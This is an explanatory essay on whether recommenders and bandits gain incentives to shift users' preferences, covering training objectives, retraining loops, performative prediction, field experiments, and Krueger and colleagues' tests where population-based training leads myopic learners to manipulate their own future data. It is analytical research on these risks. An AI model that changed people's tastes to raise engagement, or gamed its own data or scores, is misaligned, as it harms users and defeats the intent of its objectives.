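For the political feed, this comparison would show whether the hardening of the viewer's opinions helped determine what she saw. Random starting values can also cause two training runs on the same data to produce different policies, so researchers would need several runs with the credit and several without it.

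## What click predictors and contextual bandits are given credit for

The training objective of a click predictor or contextual bandit shows whether a recommendation gets credit for later clicks by a user whose preferences it has changed. A hypothetical example with two items illustrates the answer numerically.

Suppose a recommender shows a viewer one of two items at each of ten steps. She clicks on item A with probability 0.5, however often she has seen it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.4 the first time she sees it, and each showing raises that probability by 0.1 until it reaches 0.8. The rise comes from a change in what she wants, not from better information about B, so it counts as a preference shift.

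| Step | Click probability of B if shown every time | Total expected clicks from A | Total expected clicks from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

B is behind for two steps and level after three, so it first pays at a horizon of four steps. For a learner that discounts later rewards, B is worth showing if

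−0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.2γ³ + 0.3γ⁴ + 0.3γ⁵ + … > 0

Each number is B's click probability minus A's at that step (the difference is zero at the second step). The sum is positive when the discount factor γ is above about 0.52. Published systems have used discount factors both below and above this value. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) mentions a reinforcement learning recommender for news that used 0.4 and one for products that used 0.9.

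### Why the log-loss gives no credit for changing a viewer

Suppose a click predictor's log holds 1,000 first showings of B, and 400 of them ended in a click. Let p be the probability the model gives for a new viewer clicking on B. Averaged over these rows, the log-loss is

L(p) = −[0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest at p = 0.4, where it is about 0.67. The company would get more clicks if the model overestimated B and set p to 0.6. B would then outrank A, and each new viewer would yield 7.0 clicks instead of 5.0. But on the 1,000 logged rows, p = 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.75, so training moves p back towards 0.4. The extra clicks would come from future viewers, who are not in the log.

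The same holds for a model with billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change to those numbers would raise the loss fastest, and moves them the opposite way. For the log-loss the gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for row i, before the model converts it into the probability pᵢ. Each row contributes the model's error on that row multiplied by the gradient of zᵢ with respect to θ. The user's history, the item and the reaction yᵢ are fixed values in a file, so changing θ does not change them.

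In reality θ does affect which rows later logs contain, because the model helps choose what people see. Let D(θ) be the distribution of rows that would arise if the model with settings θ made the recommendations, and let ℓ be the loss on one row. The average loss over D(θ) has a gradient with two parts:

∇E[ℓ] = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ ∇log P_θ(row)]

P_θ(row) is the probability of a row under D(θ). The term with ∇ℓ measures how θ affects the predictions on given rows. The term with P_θ measures how θ affects which rows arise, including by changing users. The gradient used in training on a fixed log leaves out the term with P_θ.

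Adding the missing part would make the predictor favour users whose clicks are easy to predict, rather than maximise clicks. Even a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.69 on an item that people click on half the time, but only about 0.50 on one they click on with probability 0.8. The learner would therefore gain by giving viewers a taste for B. It would gain just as much if viewers grew tired of an item until they clicked on it with probability 0.2. Russell described a similar mechanism in *Human Compatible*, in which the algorithm makes users more predictable, but ordinary supervised training leaves out the term that would reward doing so.

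A predictor can learn that people click B more often the more they see it, and the system can still fail to use that fact. Suppose the log includes repeat showings of B, and the model's inputs include how often the viewer has seen it. The model will then learn the whole rise in B's click probability, from 0.4 to 0.8. But a system that ranks by predicted clicks will show a new viewer A, because A's predicted click probability is 0.5 and B's is only 0.4. After ten steps it has shown her A ten times, and the log has gained no rows about B. Nothing in the method corrects this, because supervised learning doesn't support exploration, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) points out.

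Models that retrieve candidates usually have similarly short-term objectives. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that engineers typically train two-tower models to predict the next item. The loss falls as the model raises the score of the item the user consumed next, relative to a sample of other items. It gives no extra weight to an item that led to more listening or viewing later.

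The argument holds for each training run separately, but earlier recommendations shape the log that a company uses to retrain its model. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) argues that this feedback gives supervised models some of the characteristics of reinforcement learning.

### Where a bandit's reward ends

A contextual bandit learns from rewards, so it does favour items that get clicks. One common way to train it is to adjust θ in the direction

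∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, a) ∇log π_θ(a | x) ]

This makes the policy π_θ more likely to repeat a choice a in context x when the reward r that followed was larger. The reward covers only the current choice. When the bandit shows B to new viewers, it records an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for A. If a viewer later clicks on B with probability 0.8, the bandit credits only those later showings, not the earlier ones that gave her a taste for B.

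The formula for ∇J is complete only if the bandit's choices don't affect which contexts come next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes this assumption as

p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ) = p(wₜ)

wₜ is the state of the world at step t, which the learner observes as its context, and aₜ is the learner's action. Neither the action nor the previous state makes any difference to the next context. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) identifies this as the key difference between the two methods, since a reinforcement learner aims to control how the contexts evolve.

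*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses a looser version. Contexts may change over time as long as the changes don't depend on the learner's choices, but the reward for a given item in a given context must keep the same distribution. Item B breaks one of these conditions, depending on what engineers include in the context. If the context includes how often the viewer has seen B, showing B changes the next context. If it doesn't, the reward for B rises while the context stays the same.

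The assumption that a person's enjoyment of something stays fixed can fail within half an hour. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) recruited crowdworkers to read comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Two of the groups saw the same number of comics from each series, but in a different order. If enjoyment of a series were fixed, the order would make no difference. For one series, the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.84. The result doesn't establish a preference shift, because boredom or a passing mood could explain it. Liu and colleagues chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them beforehand, so the effect may be smaller for music or politics.

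Some bandits in use allow for tastes that vary, which is different from allowing for the bandit's own effect on those tastes. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the balance between podcasts and music on Spotify, an audio streaming service, varies over the day and the week. It proposes a bandit that uses context to set the mix for each user. Such a bandit can follow a listener's move towards podcasts whether or not its recommendations caused it.

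When the assumption is false, the bandit misses rewards that a learner with a longer horizon could get, but it doesn't gain an incentive to change its users. In the example, it would show A for 5.0 clicks when B would have brought 7.0.

### How a bandit can reach the shifted viewer by exploring

Bandits also explore, which can change the outcome. Suppose the bandit picks an item at random in one step out of ten, so a new viewer sees B in 5% of steps. After she has seen B twice, her probability of clicking on it is 0.6, above A's 0.5. If the context includes her history with B, and the bandit has data from enough viewers like her, it will now show her B whenever it isn't exploring. Her probability of clicking on B then rises to 0.8.

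If the bandit stays with A while the two items are tied, a viewer gets her second random showing of B after 40 steps on average, and about 96% of viewers get it within 100 steps. A cruder bandit that keeps one running average of a viewer's clicks on B needs about four showings, because the low early rates keep the average low.

The bandit moves the viewer to the shifted state without having been rewarded for doing so. The two exploratory showings happened at random and brought 0.9 expected clicks, when A would have brought 1.0. Afterwards the bandit found that B brought 0.6 expected clicks per showing and chose it for that immediate reward. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to shift the viewer is present, because B brings more clicks in the long run, but it is hidden from the bandit.

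After a few hundred steps, this bandit's recommendations look much like those of a learner that planned the shift. But when it isn't exploring, the bandit shows A to a new viewer, while a learner with a long enough horizon and a good estimate of the curve shows B. An outsider would need to know which recommendations were exploratory to tell the two apart this way.

*Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) studies bandit algorithms for items like B, whose rewards rise only when the learner shows them, and never by more than they did the time before. In such problems the best policy is to keep showing whichever item would give the largest total reward over the whole horizon. With ten steps to go, that item is B, and with two it is A. A learner with this objective has an incentive to shift the viewer's preferences, so a learner called a bandit isn't necessarily myopic.

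Even then, the learner may not find the best item. It has to keep showing an item that looks worse now in case its reward rises, or give up on it, and the early showings may not reveal which is better. Fiandri and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are problems of this kind on which its losses grow in proportion to the horizon. Their proof concerns a learner that starts with no information about how each item's reward changes with repeated showings. A recommender with data from millions of earlier viewers may be able to estimate how the reward for B rises before showing it to a new viewer.

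### When every learner shows B

Suppose B starts at 0.6 instead of 0.4 and everything else stays the same. The click predictor immediately ranks B above A. The bandit does the same once it has estimated both rates, and so does a reinforcement learner with any horizon. All three show B at every step, apart from any exploration. Each viewer's probability of clicking on B rises to 0.8, and the expected number of clicks over ten steps is 7.7.

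Every kind of learner makes the same choice here, as in the earlier example of the popular angry video, so the drift is not evidence for or against an incentive to change what users want.

If a learner gets no credit for changing people, a company might prevent manipulation by keeping its recommender myopic. Carroll and colleagues respond to this proposal in their 2022 work on induced preference shifts, arguing that myopic systems can also influence users "in systematically undesirable ways".

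They illustrated the point with simulated users whose preferences were positions on a circle of content types. All the users began near the same position. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences lay there. A reinforcement learning recommender drove users' preferences to a single spot. A myopic one moved them in the same direction, though much less. Users who received random recommendations drifted the opposite way, which suggests that the myopic recommender caused the shift.

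The reinforcement learner's total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues also calculated what the same recommendations would have been worth to users who had kept their initial preferences. The myopic recommender's total fell to 1.99, and the reinforcement learner's to −0.08. By this measure the myopic recommender did less damage, but its recommendations were still worth only about a third as much under users' initial preferences.

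The simulation shows that a myopic recommender can systematically shift users' preferences, but not how often this happens to real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and the simulated users' preferences became easier to satisfy. They acknowledged that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

Their reply is about the system's effects, so it doesn't contradict the argument from the training objective, which is about what the system gets credit for. Myopia removes the reason to accept fewer clicks now in order to change someone. It therefore protects the viewer when B starts at 0.4, at least until exploration changes this, but not when B starts at 0.6. The protection can also fail when a process outside training compares whole models, as Krueger and colleagues found with some myopic learners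 in laboratory experiments.

### Bandits with long-term rewards

Engineers can bring the horizon back through their choice of reward. Suppose they define the reward for first showing an item as the number of clicks it gets over ten showings, including the first. The bandit's formula still has no γ, but B is now worth 7.0 and A 5.0, so the bandit shows B to new viewers. Any window of four or more showings would have the same effect.

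Much research on bandits still uses immediate rewards. *Progressive Horizon Learning*, a paper from Amazon, notes that it often relies on clicks or ratings, which only stand in for the long-term result the business wants. Companies have nevertheless begun to use longer rewards. Spotify used to rank podcasts on one part of its home page by the probability that a listener would try a show she had never played. According to Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, it then changed the score to

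score = P(discovery | impression) × E[active days | discovery]

An impression is an appearance of the show on the listener's screen, and a discovery is her first listen. Active days are the days she plays the show in the 60 days after discovering it, counting the day of her first listen. In a made-up example, a show that 10% of listeners try and then play on 3 days scores 0.30. A show that only 6% try but play on 8 days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher even though fewer listeners will try it.

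The drawback is the delay. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in the first version of *Impatient Bandits*, describe a choice between waiting weeks for the full reward and learning sooner from a substitute that reflects the goal imperfectly. They use a statistical model that starts from the listening histories of older shows and updates its forecast of the full reward daily as new listening data arrives. On Spotify's data, the forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations with the same data, a bandit that learned only from whether people returned the next day did much worse than one that used the forecasts.

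Zhang and colleagues report a two-month A/B test of these forecasts on hundreds of millions of users. The control group's recommender already used the 60-day score, but could learn from each discovery only after the full 60 days. With the new forecasts, active days per impression rose by 7%, while discoveries per impression fell slightly. Spotify later introduced a method based on these forecasts for all users.

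One would expect fewer discoveries now and more listening later from a recommender that gives up immediate clicks to change its users, but also from one that matches shows to listeners better. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep playing, so the gain may come from finding shows that already suit the listener. Their own hypothesis is that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form listening habits, such as returning to a podcast for each new episode. A day of listening adds the same amount to the score whether it comes from a good match, a habit or a new taste, so the recommender has an incentive to change what listeners want wherever that would bring more active days.

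This incentive is narrower than the one a reinforcement learner could have. The score counts only later listening to the recommended show, so a podcast that gave someone a taste for true crime would get no credit when she played other true crime shows. The mathematical model in *Impatient Bandits* also treats each day's users as a new group. It doesn't plan a series of recommendations for the same person, and it accounts for later behavior only through the reward.

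The version Spotify tested did no deliberate exploration. It ranked shows by their forecast rewards, which makes it closer to a supervised predictor than to a bandit. The gradient argument still applies to the forecasting model, since its training rewards accurate forecasts, not long listening. But the ranking favours shows with high forecasts, and forecast listening raises a show's score even if it comes from changed tastes. Supervised training alone therefore doesn't make a recommender myopic, because how far ahead it predicts also matters.

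Other companies and researchers also combine short-term methods with long-term goals. Netflix (2024) describes recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, but says it aims for lasting satisfaction that makes members more likely to stay. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) applies the idea to the value model by treating the weights on clicks, shares and other reactions as the learner's actions, chosen to maximise a long-term result such as retention. The models that predict each reaction can then remain myopic, while the weights favour the reactions associated with users returning.

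## Retraining loops that shift users without planning

A learner can change people even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so, and the company then retrains it on their changed behavior. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions causes a shift few people would object to, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less often. The data also change when engineers train a crash predictor on summer data and then use it in snow, but the predictor didn't cause that change.

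### Changed users and changed data

A recommender can cause this kind of shift by changing who uses the service. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. A recommender can also change what a given user clicks. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in it.

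A rising click rate doesn't show which of these has happened. Suppose half of users click on 8% of the angry videos they see and the other half on 4%, for an average of 6%. If half of the less interested group leaves, the average rises to 6.7%, although nobody clicks more than before. An analyst would have to follow the same users over time to tell whether they had changed or some had left.

A retraining loop can also distort the log while users' tastes stay the same. Suppose two videos each have a 0.5 chance of a click, and the recommender shows each of them ten times. One gets six clicks and the other gets four. Luck alone gives two such videos different totals 82% of the time. The retrained model estimates their click rates at 0.6 and 0.4, so the recommender now shows only the leader. Further showings bring the leader's estimate down towards 0.5, but the other video's estimate stays at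 0.4 because the log gains no new data on it. The recommender shows that video again only if an unlucky run takes the leader's average below 0.4, which has about a 15% chance of ever happening. After a year the log may hold thousands of clicks on one video and four on the other, and an analyst could easily mistake that gap for a taste that the recommender had created.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes a common correction for such gaps. Engineers weight each logged reaction by the inverse of the probability that the log would contain it. If that probability depends only on what the recommender shows, a reaction to an item with a 1% chance of appearing counts a hundred times as much as a reaction to one that was certain to appear. Weighting can't correct for the abandoned video, whose chance of appearing has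 fallen to zero, so the company would also have to show some videos that the recommender wouldn't otherwise choose.

Adomavicius and colleagues use "preference pollution" for a different problem, in services that ask for ratings. People who see an artificially raised predicted rating tend to rate the item higher after consuming it. The system then retrains on those ratings as if they were independent evidence of what people like. Showing people a prediction therefore tends to move their ratings toward it, whether or not they enjoyed the item more.

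### The stable point and the planner's optimum

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out where this kind of retraining leads. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They list recommendations that shape preferences as another example.

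Let D(θ) again be the distribution of data that arises when a model with settings θ is in use, and ℓ the loss on one row. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(row; θ) ], with the row drawn from D(θ)

A planner would choose the θ with the lowest performative risk, taking into account that a different θ would produce different data. Retraining doesn't do this. Each round finds the settings that best fit the data produced by the previous model:

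θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(row; θ) ], with the row drawn from D(θₜ)

If retraining settles, it reaches a stable point where the model is the best fit to the data it produces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Their example can be adapted to one video and two equally large groups of viewers. The model predicts that the first group will click with probability 0.5 + θ and the second with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the difference in taste that exists without the recommender and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the true probabilities. In this example, μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3.

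If predictions had no influence, the first group would click with probability 0.60. Suppose the company starts with a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its log shows a click rate of 0.60 in the first group, so the retrained model predicts 0.60. That prediction raises the true rate to 0.63, the next one raises it to 0.639, and the distance still to go shrinks to 30% of its previous size in each round. The process stops when the prediction equals the outcome, which means that θ = μ + εθ, or

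θ = μ / (1 − ε) ≈ 0.143

At this stable point the first group clicks with probability 0.643.

The planner minimises the average squared error, including the effect of θ on the viewers. This error works out as 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at

θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.25

The first group then clicks with probability 0.675.

| | Predicted click probability, first group | True click probability, first group | Average squared error |
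|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| Stable point of retraining | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Planner's optimum | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

Retraining has made the viewers more predictable, but less than a system aiming for predictability would have. The second group moves the other way, to 0.357 at the stable point and 0.325 at the optimum. The average over both groups therefore stays at 0.5, and the company gains clicks only if it uses the predictions to show the video mainly to the first group.

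The planner also predicts 0.75 when the truth is 0.675, because exaggerating pushes people apart and the gain in predictability outweighs the error. A calibration check on the first group would detect this planner but not the retrained model, which has also moved people but whose predictions match the outcomes exactly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find predictors that actively shape the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a recommender has left its users unchanged.

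The direction of the shift depends on the sign of the influence. If people tire of what the recommender pushes, so that ε is −0.3, the same formulas put the first group at about 0.577 at the stable point and 0.581 at the planner's optimum. Retraining then makes people less predictable than they would have been without any influence, so it has no inherent tendency to make users more predictable.

### When retraining settles

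Retraining doesn't always reach a stable point. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts. If the model gives outcome 1 a probability below one half, the outcome is always 1, and otherwise the outcome is always 0. Repeated retraining makes the model alternate forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable point if

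ε < α / β

ε measures how far the distribution of data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. α measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change when the settings or the data change. Roughly, to be sure that retraining settles, people must react weakly enough to a change in the model, and the loss must rise sharply enough as the settings move away from the best ones. If the condition on ε fails, or the loss lacks either property, retraining never settles in some cases.

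The theorem requires a loss with a single well-defined lowest point, which the losses used to train large neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes the model's effect on the data in terms of its predictions rather than its parameters, and again uses repeated retraining to find a stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the planner's optimum is within 2Lε/α of a stable point, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. So if recommendations move people only slightly, the two points are close and planning gains little over plain retraining. But this result is about prediction error. A planner that maximized clicks would have a different optimum, and the theorem doesn't limit how far that optimum could be from the stable point.

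Applying the theory to recommenders requires another strong assumption, that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the company deploys it. This assumption doesn't fit people well, because they have memories. A viewer who has come to like clock videos may still like them after the company returns to last year's model.

### Models in which tastes drift

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interests do depend on her past interactions with the recommender. She has a level of interest in each of 100 items. Her probability of clicking on an item is 0.5 when her interest in it is zero and approaches 1 as her interest grows. Each time the recommender shows an item, her interest in it changes by a fixed step, which varies by item and is at most 0.01. For about half of the items, a click raises her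 interest and an ignored showing lowers it. For the rest, the effects are reversed. For an item in the first group with the largest step, it would take about 460 more clicks than ignored showings to raise her click probability from 50% to 99%.

They compared five recommenders, each of which showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. One chose the items with the largest steps, which maximises clicks in the long run. Another knew the user's interests exactly and showed her current favourites. Two were bandits that had to learn what she liked from her clicks, and the last chose at random. The recommender that chose by step size moved the user's interests by far the fastest, followed by the one that showed current favourites, then the two bandits, then the random one. With every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about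 five items.

This ranking supports the distinction between drift and planning. Three of the recommenders drove the user to extremes without ever taking her future interests into account, and the one that chose items for their effect on her got her there sooner. But Jiang and colleagues built the drift into the model. They proved that under mild conditions a user's interest in an item wanders arbitrarily far from where it began if the recommender keeps showing it, and those conditions rule out a user whose interest settles at a moderate level. The simulation can't show whether real people's interests behave this way. Jiang and colleagues add that interests are hard to observe, and that they treated items as independent, so a taste for one never affected a taste for another.

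Adding a little randomness to the recommender that showed current favourites sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items with larger steps, but adding more slowed the drift. A constant supply of new items helped the recommenders that explored to limit drift. One of the bandits always showed untried items first, and its user stopped drifting even when new items arrived at a slowing rate. The other bandit needed a steady supply to stop the drift. The two recommenders that knew the user's interests or step sizes drove her to extremes at every rate tested. The constant arrival of new videos may not protect users of video platforms, because a new clock video can strengthen the same taste as the old ones, and the number of subjects grows much more slowly than the number of videos.

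*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) describes a remedy by Kalimeris and colleagues, who train the recommender to reach a fixed point where its recommendations no longer change users' preferences. This is a stricter goal than Perdomo and colleagues' stable point, where the model stops changing but may already have changed its users' preferences. According to the 2022 paper, the method works only with matrix factorisation, an older technique that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict how the user will react to the item.

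### A model in which tastes stay fixed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with constant preferences, so any change in behaviour had to come from the recommendations and the data. Each user chose one item per step. Users had a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy, and were more likely to pick items near the top of the list. Some recommenders trained once, and others retrained at every step on all the data so far.

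Chaney and colleagues report that the loop made users behave more like one another than an ideal recommender would have, without making them better off. More rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose behaviour had become most similar to other people's. Nobody's tastes had changed, although an observer who saw only the clicks might conclude that the recommender had given everyone the same tastes.

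The finding depends on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the person the algorithm currently rated most similar, and these pairs changed with each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) reran the simulation and also paired users by their true preferences, which stayed fixed. By the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. With the fixed pairs, not all of them did. *Simulation as Experiment* describes both measures as reasonable, so anyone claiming that retraining makes people more alike needs to specify which people they are comparing.

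### How often companies retrain

By 2023, Meta could retrain its models for Instagram's Explore page every hour, but not every large platform retrains that often. A Chinese short-video service with more than 400 million daily users updates its models in batches rather than in real time, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026).

In the two-group example, four rounds of retraining cover more than 99% of the distance to the stable point. This would take four months with monthly retraining and an afternoon with hourly retraining, if viewers respond that quickly. If a taste takes weeks to form, hourly retraining only keeps the model close to the viewers as they change. The stable point is the same in both cases because its formula has no term for time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a model also converges to this point if it takes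 one small training step per round instead of refitting completely, as a continuously updated recommender might, although the condition on people's reactions is stricter.

Retraining faster doesn't reveal the incentive to change users either. A model that trains once on a fixed file can't improve its score by changing users. Retraining creates the incentive, because today's recommendations then affect tomorrow's loss. But each update fits only rows already in the log, whether they are a month or a minute old, so the incentive stays hidden. Comparing whole models on their later results can reveal it, but a company can do that however often it retrains.

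With fast retraining, what people see can depend more on luck. Suppose one video has a click probability of 0.55 and another 0.5, and the recommender drops whichever has fewer clicks. If it decides after ten showings of each, it drops the more clickable video about a third of the time. If it waits for 1,000 showings of each, it does so about 1% of the time.

### A field experiment with sleep reminders

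Simulations can't show how large these effects are in a working recommender. Luo and colleagues had a rare chance to measure one on a Chinese platform. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day.

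Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest as a control group. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall than the control group. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among those who received one only because of the boost.

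Late-night use stayed higher after the campaign ended, by 6.9% in the first week and 3.6% in the eighth. The evidence for a lasting effect on total use is weaker. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level in three of them, and it was indistinguishable from zero after the sixth week.

The boosted group's recommendations also changed over the eight weeks after the campaign. The share of gaming videos was 3.9% larger than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

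Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from the campaign. In their account, it had been showing some people too little celebrity content and so had little data about how they would respond to it. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender then adjusted those people's feeds. This is the abandoned-video loop in reverse, with the campaign serving as exploration. Their mathematical model keeps the viewer's preference fixed and changes only the platform's estimate of it, so on this reading the experiment doesn't show a preference shift.

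They also considered explanations that involve only the viewers. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become more willing to watch the celebrity-related videos they were offered. Instead, viewers watched a larger fraction of what the recommender offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had strengthened people's attachment to the app in general, viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, should have risen too, but it didn't.

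The evidence that the recommender learned is still indirect, because Luo and colleagues inferred its update from the feeds. Some of the results fit their account poorly. If the recommender had discovered a demand for celebrity videos, their share should have risen the most, but it rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than the share of gaming videos. Luo and colleagues also report that celebrity recommendations increased most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who had got into the habit of watching at 2 a.m. might have received different videos for that reason alone.

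It is also unclear how much retraining contributed. Both groups used the same underlying models, so any change to the shared parameters would have affected both. The difference between the groups must have come mainly from each user's recorded data, such as recent viewing, which can change a user's feed without changing the shared model. If retraining on data from the campaign did change the shared parameters, the control group's feeds moved in the same direction, and the comparison understates the total effect.

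The experiment does show a recommender missing an opportunity to increase viewing. The ranking formula scored each video by the reactions it was likely to get, and without the boost the reminders usually scored too low to appear. Yet showing them led to weeks of extra late-night viewing. A system that planned for long-term viewing and could predict this effect would have had an incentive to show the reminders without any campaign.

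## How testing and tuning can reward what training does not

Ordinary training gives a myopic recommender no credit for changing its users, even if the company retrains it every hour. But companies also compare whole versions of a recommender and keep the ones with better results. Any process outside training that does this is a selection loop. The results can include clicks from people whose tastes a version has changed. Krueger and colleagues ran small experiments to test whether adding such a loop changes what a myopic learner does.

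### Population-based training

The main loop in their experiments is population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2017. It trains many learners in parallel, each with its own starting values and learning rate, which sets how far a training step moves the parameters. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it scores every learner and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to the learners' settings, such as the learning rate, and training continues.

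It is a strong form of selection because it copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, and because it selects many times within a single training run. Copying the parameters can preserve a behaviour that one learner found by chance. Many other tuning methods choose only settings, so they can affect the parameters only through those settings.

### A prediction task with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues designed two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program. In each task, a learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing its own future data. It fails the test if it does well by changing the data.

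In the first task, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number at the previous step, it is exactly 0.

Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that predicts 0 for both numbers has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. If it instead predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first falls to 0, so the total is about 1.25. This shortcut lowers the total error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

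Ordinary training doesn't find it. Each training step moves a prediction towards the number that has just come up, so the prediction for the second number settles near 0. A higher prediction reduces the error on the other number one step later, but the gradient doesn't include that effect.

### A game against one's past self

The second task adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous action:

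| | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 1/2 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next, whatever the learner did before. Always defecting therefore earns −1/2 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. The learner can't observe its previous action, and its only parameter sets its probability of defecting. It trains by reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counts.

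A learner passes this test by defecting. Cooperation is the undesirable behaviour here because it means the learner gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances, as a recommender does when it shows someone an unpopular video to give them a taste for it.

The learners almost always passed both tests without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training, although the loss and the rewards were the same. They failed more often when the population was larger (Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when the interval was shorter. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to use the shortcut, and a shorter interval gives the loop more chances to copy that learner.

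### Why myopic learners cooperated

One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the training inside it. Population-based training scored each learner on its reward at the last step of the interval, which depends on what it did just before. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer reinforcement learner that maximised the total reward over the interval. The inner learners again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

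Under population-based training, however, the learners cooperated even with an interval of one step, because their policies change slowly and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too. Steady cooperators therefore score 0 and steady defectors score −1/2, so the loop copies the cooperators. A learner that has just switched to defecting scores 1/2 for one step, and the loop may copy it, but it scores −1/2 from the next step on.

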